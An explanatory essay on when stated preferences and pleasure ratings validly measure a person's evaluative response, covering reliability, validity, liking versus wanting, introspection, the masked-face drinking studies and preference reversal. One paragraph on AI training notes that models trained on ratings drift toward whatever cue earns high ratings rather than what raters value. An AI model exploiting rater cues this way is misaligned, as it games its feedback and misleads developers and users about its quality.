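# When stated preferences and pleasure ratings can stand in for a person's evaluative response, and when they come apart

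## What a rating is supposed to stand in for

Psychologists, economists, national statistics offices and companies that build AI systems ask people which options they prefer and how much they liked them. They treat the answers as measurements of a reaction inside the person. Nobody else can observe that reaction, so the answer has to stand in for it. This usually works, and people rely on it every day. For example, a guest who says he likes the soup usually does. But a reaction is different from a statement about it, and even a sincere person can misreport their own reaction.

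Suppose a woman in a museum shop is looking at two posters, a photograph of a harbour at dusk and an abstract pattern of orange squares. The harbour gives her a mild, steady pleasure. The squares please her less, and after half a minute they start to irritate her. A researcher asks which poster she prefers, and she says the harbour. He then asks her to rate how much pleasure each one gave her from 0 to 10, and she gives the harbour 7 and the squares 4.

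Her *evaluative response* to a poster is her positive or negative reaction to it, which the researcher cannot observe directly and which she may misjudge. Her answer "the harbour" is a *preference report*, a statement that she prefers one thing to another or a choice she makes only because a researcher asked for one. The 7 and the 4 are *pleasure ratings*, numbers or categories she uses to rate how pleasant something is or how much she likes it. The researcher uses each kind of answer as a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for a quantity he cannot observe.

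The preference report ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. The ratings also seem to show the size of the gaps, but only if a step from 4 to 5 means as much to her as a step from 6 to 7. She might also prefer the harbour for reasons that have little to do with pleasure, say because it would suit her sister's hallway.

Survey statisticians also use "proxy" to mean a person who answers on someone else's behalf. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, rules out such answers in its guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, which is how people experience and evaluate their own lives. This rule makes sense if people have a way of knowing their own reactions that others lack, and how reliable it is makes up a large part of the problem.

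### From reaction to awareness to report

The woman's reaction to the poster, her awareness of that reaction, and what she tells the researcher when she rates it 7 are three different things.

Her reaction can mislead the researcher even if she reports it accurately. Suppose she has just had a good lunch and everything in the shop looks charming. Her 7 accurately reports real pleasure, but the researcher will be wrong if he attributes that pleasure to the harbour. Melchionne, in *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, lists this among the common difficulties of looking at art, saying that feelings shift so much over time that viewers cannot tell whether the work, their mood or their surroundings caused them.

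A viewer can be unaware of how she feels in two ways. She may be so absorbed in looking that she never considers her feelings, though it is disputed whether someone can have a pleasure without noticing it at all. Or she may consider her feelings and misjudge them. For example, she may believe that a person of her education ought to enjoy abstract art, and so mistake her irritation with the squares for fascination.

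She needs *introspective access* here, the ability to report a mental state because she has it rather than by inferring it from outside evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) illustrates the contrast with someone who concludes that he likes Thai food because he has noticed himself driving across town to get it. His conclusion may well be true, but a neighbour who saw him make the trips could have reached it too. Similarly, the woman might remember that she owns four pictures of harbours and infer that she likes this one.

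Most philosophers, according to the same entry, would call a process introspective only if it yields judgments about one's own mind alone, as it is now or was a moment ago. The time limit matters a good deal for questionnaires, because one form may put questions about the present, future and past above identical scales. She could answer "How much pleasure is this giving you?" by introspection, but "How much will you enjoy it on your wall next year?" calls for a forecast, and "How much did you enjoy last spring's exhibition?" calls for memory.

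Many philosophers add the further condition that introspection detects a state that already exists, so that the judgment depends causally on the state. Others think self-knowledge often works differently, and that a person who judges "I prefer the harbour" may partly be making up her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evaluations and conscious experiences are both usual targets of introspection, but there may be no single mechanism for introspecting both. So a person could be good at reporting a feeling of pleasure and poor at reporting a standing preference, or the reverse.

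She then has to report her feeling. She may know exactly how she feels but have no idea whether to call it a 6 or an 8, or she may suspect that the researcher designed the squares himself and add two points out of kindness. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) lists errors in answering questions about life satisfaction that can be divided the same way. People may fail to know the answer because they misremember their feelings or give weight to irrelevant information. They may also fail to report it accurately because they can't turn a feeling into a response on the researcher's scale or are unwilling to answer honestly.

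It is useful to separate the steps because a remedy for one does not fix another. Anonymity helps reduce the two points added out of kindness, but not the error of a woman who has mistaken her irritation for fascination, since she would write the same thing on an unsigned form.

### What would make the rating a good one

Height can be checked with a tape measure, but Lucas points out that subjective evaluations have no such gold standard. Researchers therefore have to judge the quality of ratings indirectly, which they do in two ways.

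*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account, each rating X is the sum of a "true score" T and an error E, where T is the average rating the person would give over many imaginary repetitions:

X = T + E, and reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

If the woman's ratings of many posters have a variance of 5, and differences in T account for 4 of it, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers often estimate the figure by asking again. The correlation between the two rounds equals the reliability if T has stayed the same, the random errors are equally large in both rounds, and an error in one round has no connection with an error in the other. (Someone who simply remembers her earlier answer and repeats it breaks the last condition, and makes the measure look better than it is.)

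A person's "true score" is her average answer, though the term sounds as if it means her real pleasure. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) point out in *Validity and Truth* that if the thing to be measured is the true score, then every test is valid by definition, because each test measures its own true score perfectly. A visitor who gives 7 to any poster in a gilt frame and 4 to all the others has very stable true scores, but they reflect the frames rather than the posters.

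*Validity* is the degree to which a measure reflects what it is meant to measure, though specialists disagree about how to define it. Lucas quotes an influential definition by the psychologist Samuel Messick, who treats validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on the scores. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. For ratings of the posters to be valid in this sense, there must be some pleasure, and differences in that pleasure must cause differences in the ratings.

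In practice, researchers mostly gather correlations. They check whether a rating agrees with other measures of the same thing and whether it correlates with what theory predicts. For instance, people who report low job satisfaction should leave their jobs more often. Lucas reviews a good deal of such evidence for wellbeing questions and thinks it supports them well. The evidence counts for something, because a number unrelated to anyone's feelings would be unlikely to correlate with so many other things, but it doesn't establish what the number measures. *Validity and Truth* argues that average scores correlate with many attributes at once, so if measuring were just correlating, everything would, absurdly, measure everything else to some extent. Looking for a correlation with "something out there" also assumes that the something exists.

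The same paper describes a stricter standard from latent variable models, which treat observed answers as signs of an unobserved quantity. In the simplest of these models, the expected score rises with that quantity and depends on nothing else. Two posters that please the woman equally should then get the same expected rating whatever their frames. If the one in the gilt frame gets a higher expected rating, the rating is biased. Hardly any real rating could always meet this standard, which is a good reason to treat validity as a matter of degree.

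A researcher can avoid this issue by using numbers only to represent her preferences. If she prefers the harbour to the squares, the squares to a portrait, and the harbour to the portrait, he can assign the three posters numbers that preserve her order. In what theorists call fundamental measurement, measuring requires only a faithful representation of observed relations, so he need not suppose that a quantity inside her caused them. This approach is reasonable if he only wants to predict which poster she will pick next. To claim that he has measured her pleasure, however, he must meet the causal definition, because he is then claiming that her response caused her report.

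### Four ways a report can stand to a response

Suppose the researcher's sheet has one word on it, "harbour". Here is what may have happened.

- **The report matches the response because the response produced it.** She liked the harbour more, noticed that she did, and said so. Had the squares pleased her more, she would have said "squares".
- **The report matches for another reason.** The harbour has a card beside it that reads "Our bestseller", and she names the harbour because of the card. As it happens she does like it more. Her report is *right for the wrong reason*: it agrees with her response, but the response did not produce it, and she would have said the same had the squares pleased her more.
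- **The report differs from the response.** She liked the squares more, and she said "harbour" because she misread her own reaction or because the researcher seemed to be hoping for it.
- **There was no settled response to match.** She barely reacted to either poster, or her feelings swung back and forth, and she came up with an answer because somebody had asked her for one.

Having no settled response is easy to confuse with indifference. A woman whom both posters please equally has a definite response, and "no preference" would report it correctly. If the form forces her to pick one, the form causes the error. If she has no settled response, even "no preference" can't be correct, because there is no response to report. The rating then fails the first condition in the causal definition of validity, which is that the attribute exists.

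Real cases will often have more than one cause. The card and the pleasure may both push her towards the harbour, and it is then useful to ask how much what she said would have changed if the pleasure had been different.

A report that is right for the wrong reason can, for a while, be more accurate than one based on the person's own reaction. Say the shop puts its bestseller card on whichever poster of a pair has sold better, and the woman's taste is ordinary enough that she prefers the poster with the card in 90 pairs out of 100. If she goes by the card alone, 90 of her 100 reports are correct. A visitor who ignores the cards and consults her own reaction every time, but misreads it in one pair out of five, gets 80 right. In this shop, anyone who only wants to know which posters people like should prefer the reports of the woman who reads the cards.

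Then the manager moves the cards to posters he has overstocked, regardless of what anyone likes. The conscientious visitor still gets 80, but the card reader drops to about 50, which is chance. (This assumes that a card changes only what she says. It might also make her enjoy the poster more, which would be a different effect.) Asking her again would not reveal the drop, because she follows the cards just as closely after the change as before, so her answers repeat perfectly in each period.

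The card is a *cue*, an observable feature that can influence a rating, as price, position or length can. As long as a cue and the evaluative response vary together, the researcher can't tell from the answers alone which of them he is recording. To find out, he would have to vary one without the other. Ordinary changes can break this link, such as using the questionnaire in another shop or with visitors whose tastes are less typical. A supplier might also learn which cues raters rely on and start printing "Bestseller" on every product.

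For some purposes, a wrong reason does immediate harm. Melchionne imagines a viewer who enjoys a Cézanne and knows the art-historical theory that Cézanne's greatness rests on his use of colour. The viewer says he likes the painting because of its colour. He may have noticed this in his experience, or he may have inferred it from the theory, assuming that colour must be what affects a viewer like him. His report that he likes the painting could be accurate even if his explanation comes from the theory rather than his experience, but a critic could not then learn from that explanation how the colour affected him.

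### Who depends on the answers

Wellbeing research has the most official standing of the fields that work this way. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and the OECD notes that governments also use such data in cost-benefit analysis and budgeting. If the proxy fails, a ministry can pay for a programme that changed people's answers but not their lives, or scrap one that helped.

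Critics and theorists of taste have collected far less data, but mistakes about what people enjoy may undermine their work more. Melchionne argues that theories of taste presuppose that people know the nature, degree and sources of their satisfactions, and that philosophers have focused on whether one person's taste can be better than another's. That dispute is pointless if neither person can say reliably what he enjoyed. Melchionne calls the problem "aesthetic unreliability", but in the terms used here it is chiefly a failure of validity, since a viewer can be wrong about his pleasure in the same way every time. The problem also affects criticism, because a critic who explains what makes a painting work is trying to explain an experience, and needs to have identified that experience correctly.

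Economists use stated preferences to value things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake or a quieter street. They can treat the answers as only a guide to how people would choose or vote, and can do so more comfortably than others who use such answers. But an economist who says that people would be better off with the cleaner lake is making a claim about what is good for them, and what people say or choose does not establish that claim without further argument.

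Developers of AI systems collect ratings of their models' responses and use them to train the next version. Here too, the gap between what people say they value and what they reward is a concern, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the two directly. If raters go by a cue, developers end up with a system that is good at supplying that cue. They are also in a worse position than the researcher in the shop, who could hope that the cards would stay where they were. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns high ratings, so it tends to lead the model to cases where the cue no longer matches the rater's evaluative response.

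## Deciding which response is being measured, and whether its owner can miss it

The woman in the museum shop gave the harbour photograph 7 out of 10. If the researcher asked "How much do you like it?", she could have based that number on the pleasure she felt as she looked at it, an urge to take it home, or a judgment that it was a good photograph. Or she might have felt very little and answered from her knowledge that people find harbours at dusk pleasant.

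These states usually go together, so the vague question often does no harm. But a researcher who needs to measure one in particular has to know when it can occur without the others. Pleasure and wanting are both reactions to the poster. The shopper's judgment that the photograph is good may rest on a reaction, or on standards that she has learned and can apply without feeling anything. Her knowledge that harbours count as pleasant isn't a reaction, since she had it before she walked into the shop. If the researcher wants to measure her pleasure, a 7 that comes from this knowledge may be accurate, but it isn't based on what she felt.

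### Liking a thing and wanting it

*Liking* is the pleasure a thing gives, and *wanting* is the pull to obtain it. Much of the evidence that the brain handles them separately comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, who work with rats. Rats can't rate their pleasure, so the researchers watch their faces. A rat that likes a taste sticks out its tongue and licks its lips, and one that dislikes it gapes and shakes its head.

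Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, review what happens when researchers alter the chemistry of the nucleus accumbens, a small reward-related structure deep in the front of the brain. Drugs that activate its opioid receptors increase both the rats' liking reactions to sweetness and their wanting. Dopamine seems to work differently. Many neuroscientists have treated its release there as a common currency for reward of every kind, but the evidence in the review ties it to wanting and not to liking. (The tongue and lip movements are themselves a proxy, of course. Nobody has asked the rat.)

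Addiction is the clearest case in people. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015), a review of research on the loss of pleasure in psychiatric disorders, describes how an addicted person's wanting for a drug grows over time independently of liking for it. If a researcher asked such a person to choose between the drug and a good dinner, the choice would be a poor guide to which he would enjoy more.

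Depression is harder to interpret. The standard American diagnostic manual treats decreased interest and decreased pleasure as one symptom, and Rømer Thomsen and colleagues object that this conflates motivation with enjoyment. Some depressed patients still show ordinary liking when researchers give them something pleasant during a test. The reviewers suggest that these patients may value the pleasure less than they used to, and so report less of it on questionnaires about remembered or imagined pleasures. A low score could therefore mean that the patient has lost the pleasure, has lost the motivation to seek it, or still feels the pleasure but values it less.

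Some questionnaires make this worse by mixing items about liking with items about wanting. One older scale includes an item about never having been much pleased by the sound of rustling leaves, which concerns liking, and another about having little desire to try new foods, which concerns wanting. A clinician who adds up the answers can't tell which of the two a patient has lost. Newer scales keep them apart. On one, respondents think of a favourite food, rate how pleasant it would be to eat it, and then separately rate how much they want to. This is an improvement, but the reviewers note that nobody had yet tested the scale's measurement properties, and respondents can easily think the two questions mean the same thing.

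### Feeling pleasure and knowing that a thing is pleasant

Psychologists use *valence* for the positive or negative character of something. Assaf Kron, Oksana Itkes and their colleagues at the University of Haifa distinguish two meanings of the word. *Affective valence* is the positive or negative character of a person's feelings, while *semantic valence* is part of her knowledge about the object. For example, someone who watches a news item about a car accident knows that car accidents are bad but may feel nothing.

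Repetition is one way to separate feeling from knowledge of valence. *Semantic and Affective Representations of Valence* (Hamzani, Mazar and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier experiment by the same group in which repeated exposure to the same stimuli changed the measures connected with feeling but not people's knowledge of valence. This fits ordinary experience, in which a nurse may stop being upset by wounds without coming to believe that wounds are pleasant.

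Hamzani and colleagues then tested whether instructions could steer people towards reporting their feelings or their knowledge. They explained the difference to two groups, telling the first to report only what they felt and the second to report what they knew about the stimulus. A third group was asked to report their feelings without hearing the explanation. The researchers recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, changes in heart rate, and electrical changes in the skin. The first group's reports predicted these responses consistently better than the second group's, and the third group's fell in between.

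If everyone had been reporting the same thing, the instructions should not have made this kind of difference. The middling result matters most for practice because most researchers ask about feelings without explaining what they are not asking about. It suggests that some of their respondents' knowledge influences the answers. The better instructions reduced that influence but may not have eliminated it.

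General knowledge probably influences reports of feelings most when the feelings are weak. The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed that people report their feelings when they can access them and otherwise rely on general knowledge. This can happen when people recall something distant, but Hamzani and colleagues note that it can also happen while they are looking at the thing, if the feeling is faint. Feelings produced in the laboratory tend to be faint, since ethics committees limit how much distress psychologists can cause. The same worry applies to ratings of posters in a museum shop, and of most things that people rate as part of their jobs.

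### Judging a thing good and enjoying it

Khor (2025), in *Aesthetic Hedonism and the Problem with Aesthetic Akrasia*, introduces *aesthetic akrasia*, a mismatch between how good a person judges a work to be and how much he likes it. Khor's example is a man who comes out of *Citizen Kane* and says that it is a brilliant film but not to his liking. The mismatch can also go the other way. The film critic Roger Ebert admitted that he could not defend the script or the acting of *The Mummy*, but that nearly every minute of it had cheered him.

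The man can see what is good about the film's editing and its treatment of its hero, and can explain it to his friends, but something other than ignorance or confusion keeps him from enjoying it. Khor mentions a reader who struggles with *Pride and Prejudice* because Elizabeth Bennet reminds her of her sister. Her difficulty reflects her feelings about her sister rather than the quality of the novel.

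Khor wants to use such cases against *aesthetic hedonism*, the view that a work's aesthetic value consists in its capacity to give a certain kind of pleasure. The hedonist could reasonably reply that a film can have the capacity to please without pleasing this man. A researcher doesn't need to settle the matter. On either view, if she asks the man to rate *Citizen Kane* from 0 to 10, he could honestly write 9 or 3, and she won't know which question he has answered. The evidence does have a weakness, because it relies on what people say about their own enjoyment, and someone who insists that he hated every minute of a fashionable film may be mistaken or showing off.

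Liking and pleasantness may even differ. Many people value Picasso's *Guernica* but would think it odd to call it pleasant. Tiihonen (2021), in *I Know What I Like When I See It*, looked for a difference within the first second or two of a response by timing people as they rated pictures and sounds. Tiihonen predicted that people would rate pleasantness faster, because they can detect pleasant features rapidly. Instead, they rated liking faster, especially for pictures, while their speed in rating pleasantness did not differ significantly between pictures and sounds. Tiihonen concludes that the two scales refer to separate processes. Response times alone seem to me too weak to support this, since people could answer one question faster because its wording is more familiar. The work is also a preprint that no journal had reviewed.

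Which of these states to measure depends on what the answers are for. A shop manager deciding how many harbours to order should measure wanting. A critic trying to explain an experience needs to measure enjoyment, and a prize jury needs the judgment of quality. Problems arise when a researcher measures one of these and reports it as another.

### Whether a pleasure can escape the person who has it

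Suppose the researcher has asked clearly about pleasure, and the woman is trying to report pleasure and nothing else. Could she still miss it?

Many of the best-known psychologists would have found the idea of an unfelt pleasure absurd. Winkielman and Berridge, in *Unconscious Emotion*, trace this view through William James, who held that emotion requires conscious feeling, and Sigmund Freud, who allowed that an emotion's causes could be unconscious but not the emotion itself. If they were right, every pleasure is felt, but some pleasures might still be misreported, because someone might feel a pleasure without believing that she feels it.

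To close that gap, a philosopher needs the further principle that when a minimally rational person is in a state of mind, she believes that she is in it. Christoph Jaeger calls this *self-intimation*. On this principle, if the harbour pleases the woman, she believes that it does, and only dishonesty or trouble with the scale could make her report wrong.

According to Melchionne, Jaeger thinks that people who accept this principle are in an awkward position. They usually also accept first-person authority, which means taking a person's sincere word about her own feelings. But sometimes a person sincerely says, "I don't know whether I'm enjoying this." If she has authority about her feelings, others should take her word for that too, and then she feels something without knowing it.

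A defender could reply that if she doesn't believe she is enjoying the poster, then she isn't. But she would presumably also know if she weren't enjoying it, and would have said so instead of saying that she didn't know. So the defender has to add that she is in no definite state either way. That will sometimes be true, but it is hard to believe that it is true every time someone says they don't know whether they are enjoying something. Jaeger's argument shows only that people can be ignorant of their feelings, not how often they are.

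Sydney Shoemaker defends a more modest position, limited to what he calls "humdrum" self-knowledge, the kind people express when they say that they itch, or are hungry or bored. This is much easier to accept, because it would be strange for someone to be bored stiff by a lecture for an hour, consider the question carefully, and sincerely deny being bored. But the restriction excludes much of what a researcher needs. It covers "The squares bore me", but not "The harbour pleases me a little more than the portrait did", which compares two mild feelings, one of which is over.

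People rarely go wrong about a vivid colour or a sharp pain in good conditions, but Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether such cases are typical of our judgments about experience or merely the best ones. Melchionne thinks we judge our own taste much less reliably. Someone who wants to deal with her unhappiness needs to know not only that she is unhappy but also what it feels like, where it comes from, and whether she used to be happier. A person with a developed taste needs to know similar things about her pleasures. This argument is persuasive about taste but less so about single ratings, because a person could be very bad at explaining and ranking her pleasures and still know that she is having one.

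Melchionne, drawing on Victoria McGeer, argues that the worry about self-knowledge concerns how well people interpret and explain their own reactions, which they can do badly whatever feelings turn out to be. The worry therefore doesn't depend on a picture of feelings as inner objects that people inspect, though some philosophers suspect that it does and think the picture is mistaken.

Daniel Haybron calls the resulting condition *affective ignorance*. To explain how it could arise, the psychologist Jonathan Schooler distinguishes between having an experience and being explicitly aware of having it. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they had been thinking about lunch. Their thoughts about lunch were conscious, but until then they hadn't noticed they were having them. Someone absorbed in a chess game could likewise enjoy it and realise only afterwards that she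 had.

This claim is milder than it may sound, because the chess player feels her pleasure throughout. A defender of self-intimation could keep most of the principle by saying that the player *would* believe she was enjoying herself if she stopped to consider it. The researcher's question would then give her that belief by prompting her to stop. But Schooler also holds that people can distort an experience while describing it to themselves, which the question doesn't correct and may cause.

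### Moran's appeal to responsibility

Richard Moran concedes that introspection is often inaccurate, but denies that people's authority over their own minds depends on accuracy. On his view, the woman is responsible for her "I prefer the harbour" because she is partly making up her mind when she says it. Even a friend who could predict her choices better than she can would not be entitled to decide the matter for her.

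Krista Lawlor replies that a person can reach an attitude by deliberating and still lack authority when she says she has it. The woman might reason that abstract art is more rewarding, conclude that she prefers the squares, and then never look at them again. Melchionne sides with Lawlor, who thinks people's later conduct is a better basis for their authority, though conduct is an imperfect proxy too.

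A researcher can accept nearly all of Moran's argument and still not know whether the woman's 7 matches her pleasure. If she is responsible for saying 7, it is up to her to defend the rating, but it may still be inaccurate. Moran also limits his claim to a central range of cases in which a person can count as the author of the state itself. Preferences may well be among them, but pleasure mostly isn't, since nobody can enjoy a poster just by deciding to. His argument therefore supports preference reports more than pleasure ratings.

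### The masked-face experiments

Philosophical argument can show that a hidden response is possible, but not that anyone has one. Piotr Winkielman and Berridge tried to produce one in the laboratory. They needed people whose reaction was strong enough to change their behavior, but who reported no change in feeling when asked at the time.

An earlier experiment had come close. Winkielman and two other colleagues flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to recognise, and found that the faces shifted people's ratings of Chinese characters. Afterwards the participants remembered no change in mood. But Winkielman and Berridge acknowledge that the participants might have had a feeling and forgotten it.

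In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) therefore measured feelings straight after the faces. In their first study, 39 students rated their thirst and then sorted photographs of neutral faces into male and female. Just before each neutral face, the computer showed another face for 16 milliseconds. For each student, the hidden faces in the eight test trials were all happy, all neutral or all angry. When the researchers later flashed such faces and asked which of two had appeared, the students picked correctly 51.6% of the time, about chance.

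After the sorting task, each student rated how pleasant and how aroused he or she felt, and also received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink to pour and drink freely. Half did the ratings before the drink and half after. An electronic scale secretly recorded the amounts. These are the estimates for thirsty students:

| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poured (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
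| Drunk (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Mood (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Thirsty students poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones, and drank nearly four times as much. Their reported mood was, if anything, slightly worse after happy faces, but the difference was not significant. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty.

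In the second study, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. They also completed a standard 20-adjective mood questionnaire, in case the two simple scales had missed something. Students who rated the drink first would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, but only a sip or two more after angry ones. The mood scores barely differed, at 1.18 and 1.14.

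#### What the faces changed

The faces changed what the students would pay for the drink and how much more of it they wanted, but not how delicious or sweet they said it was. Winkielman and colleagues explain that the faces altered the drink's *incentive value*, its power to attract a thirsty person. In the terms used here, the faces changed wanting but not reported liking. The data therefore separate wanting from liking as much as they separate felt reactions from unfelt ones, which complicates the most striking interpretation of the experiments. *What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) presents them as a case for unconscious "liking", with quotation marks to show that the reaction need not involve any conscious pleasure.

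The wanting was not hidden either, since the students in the second study reported it when the researchers asked how much more they would like to drink. They did not report any change in general mood, but a person can want a drink more without feeling more cheerful. If any response was hidden, it was the students' reaction to the faces, which then influenced a response to the drink that they could report.

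The timing of the mood ratings is also a problem. In the second study, the faces affected price only among students who rated the drink before their mood. Those who rated their mood first offered 33 cents and 34 cents, so either the effect had faded or the questionnaire had disrupted it. No group, then, both showed the effect on price and rated their mood straight after seeing the faces. The first study is stronger on this point, because Winkielman and Berridge say that the faces influenced drinking even in students who had rated their feelings first.

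#### Whether the mood ratings were too coarse

To the objection that the students felt something the scales didn't detect, Winkielman and colleagues reply that the scales could detect differences between people, since mood and arousal ratings correlated at 0.52, and that a reaction strong enough to double what people poured should be strong enough to notice. They concede that a negative result is never conclusive.

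The published significance level for thirsty students in the first study gives a rough idea of how inconclusive this result is. It implies a 95% range for mood after happy faces that runs from about 2 points lower than after angry faces to about 0.7 points higher, on an 11-point scale. Happy faces could therefore have lifted mood by half a point without the study detecting it. Even a difference that small could matter, because nobody knows how large a feeling it takes to make a thirsty student pour another 40 ml of lemon-lime drink.

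Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the procedure with 50 students and added faces that stayed on screen long enough to see. Students drank more after happy faces than after negative ones, whether the faces were hidden (about 34 grams against 27) or visible (41 against 32), with no significant difference between the two conditions. Mood again did not change significantly. In a second experiment, 48 students saw visible pictures or words for things like dogs and guns. Positive pictures also increased drinking without a detectable change in mood. So the lack of a detectable mood change may have little to do with hiding the faces.

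The later paper is also more cautious. It calls the conclusion about feelings "very tentative", says that supporting it properly would ideally take much larger samples, and suggests that more sensitive measures, or people more attuned to their bodies, might reveal a feeling. The detailed mood questionnaires from the first experiment were also lost because of an experimenter's error. The drinking effect has appeared more than once, in small samples from one research group, but the claim that participants felt nothing still rests on failures to find a difference.

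#### Whether an unfelt reaction would be emotional

Even if better measures also found no feeling, someone could object that the faces merely brought "good" or "bad" to mind, and that this idea affected how the students thought about the drink. Winkielman and colleagues answer that a general idea of goodness should also have raised the deliciousness ratings, and that its effect should not have depended on thirst. The second part of that answer is now weaker, because thirst made no difference to the effect of pictures in the second of the 2018 experiments.

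In their 2011 chapter, Winkielman and colleagues set out what an unfelt reaction must involve to count as affective. The organism has to assess something as positive or negative, and the assessment has to temporarily change several systems together, such as the muscles, heart and hormones. This sensibly excludes reflexes and single-celled animals. But the drinking studies didn't record any of these systems, so they can't show that their participants' reactions met this standard. Other researchers have found that hidden faces trigger small facial movements, which is some support, but they tested different people on different tasks.

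### What it means to call the report wrong

The woman might stand in front of the harbour for five minutes, smiling slightly, and then say sincerely that it does nothing for her. Whether she is wrong depends on what was going on while she stood there.

She may have felt pleasure without noticing it. In that case her report is simply false, and she is the person best placed to correct it. The researcher can ask her to look again and attend to how she feels, but she will then be reporting the pleasure of a second, more self-conscious look.

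If instead she had a positive reaction that she never felt, she is right that she felt no pleasure, and closer attention won't change her answer. Her statement is false only if "it does nothing for me" means that the harbour had no effect on her at all. The researcher is right to record 0 for her pleasure, but wrong to treat that 0 as her whole evaluative response. To find the rest of the response, he would need evidence from her body or behaviour, and a reason to call it a response to the poster rather than just a cause of her standing still.

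The remaining possibility is that her liking consists only in the best report she can give. She can still lie, misread the scale, or blurt out an answer that she would take back a moment later. But if she considers the question properly and answers honestly, no further fact could make her wrong. What counts as considering it properly then matters a lot, because she might answer differently when rested than when hungry, and some psychologists think that people often construct a preference while answering. The researcher also cannot claim that her report is valid in the causal sense, because there is no separate pleasure that could have caused it, but he can still find out whether she would give the same answer tomorrow.

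## Choosing how and when to ask

Before the researcher asks the woman again, he has to decide what kind of answer he wants. In the museum shop, he had her name a favourite and then rate both posters from 0 to 10 while she looked at them. He could instead have asked what she would pay for each, waited until she reached the exit, or told her to explain her tastes first. People's answers depend on the method, sometimes enough to change which poster ranks higher.

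### Rating, pricing and choosing

Someone who prefers one thing to another ought to put a higher value on it as well. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often fail to do this with gambles. Here is an invented pair of the kind they studied:

- Gamble A offers a 90% chance of winning $10.
- Gamble B offers a 10% chance of winning $90.

Gamble A offers a 90% chance of winning $10, and gamble B offers a 10% chance of winning $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Given pairs like this, many people choose A, which they will probably win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, many of the same people ask more for B, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

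Suppose the woman chooses A over B, then prices A at $8 and B at $15. If she stood by all her answers, a dealer could sell her B for $15, let her swap it for A, and buy A from her for $8. She would be $7 poorer and have neither A nor B. A researcher would report that she prefers A if he had seen only her choice, but B if he had seen only her prices.

A common explanation is that people give extra weight to whichever feature resembles the answer they have to produce. A price is in dollars, so someone pricing a gamble starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between gambles doesn't need a dollar figure and can just ask herself which one she is more likely to win. If this is right, a person who chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other is weighing the prize and the odds differently for each question, and neither answer is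 a slip.

This can happen without gambling. As a made-up example, suppose that people judge snacks by a weighted sum of taste and healthiness, and that a man gives an apple 5 for taste and 9 for healthiness, and crisps 8 and 3. If taste gets 70% of the weight when he rates how much he likes them, the crisps win by 6.5 to 6.2. If taste gets only half the weight when he chooses one to eat, the apple wins by 7 to 5.5. A researcher with both kinds of answer can estimate the weights separately for each. If the weights differ, a model fitted to the ratings will mispredict choices, however carefully the man answered.

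Ratings and choices still agree a good deal in ordinary cases. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 students rated five posters and soon afterwards chose one to take home. The correlation between a student's ratings and choice averaged 0.60. This figure understates the agreement, because the correlation can't reach 1 unless the student gave all four rejected posters the same rating.

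A direct comparison is better if the researcher wants to know which of two posters the woman would take, and it spares her from deciding what a rating of 7 means. But it also draws her attention to whatever differs between them. She might reject a poster because its paper is slightly thinner than the other's, which she would never notice once it was on her wall. Rating posters one at a time is closer to how she will live with one, but she has to supply her own standard, and it may change as she works through the pile. The price she says she would pay depends on how much she likes a poster, but also on what she can afford and what she thinks posters usually cost.

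### During the experience or afterwards

A film, unlike a poster, changes while a person watches it, and so does the person's enjoyment. A researcher can have viewers turn a dial to rate their enjoyment as they watch, or ask them for a single rating at the end, which will depend on what they remember.

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published the best-known experiment showing what memory leaves out. In one trial, their 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which most people still found painful, but less so. When the volunteers had to choose which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more.

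Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one (the *peak-end effect*) and take little account of how long it lasted (*duration neglect*). Suppose a volunteer's pain stays at 8 out of 10 for the first minute of both trials, then falls steadily to 6 in the longer one. The peak-end average is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so he remembers the long one as milder. If he added up his pain second by second, the short trial would come to 480 and the long one to about 690.

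Whether his memory has misled him depends on what the researcher wants to know. His overall judgment is a poor measure of how much pain he felt, but a good guide to what he will agree to do again. With films, an ending can also change the value of what came before it. A viewer who says the last five minutes ruined a thriller may still remember that she enjoyed the hour and a half before them.

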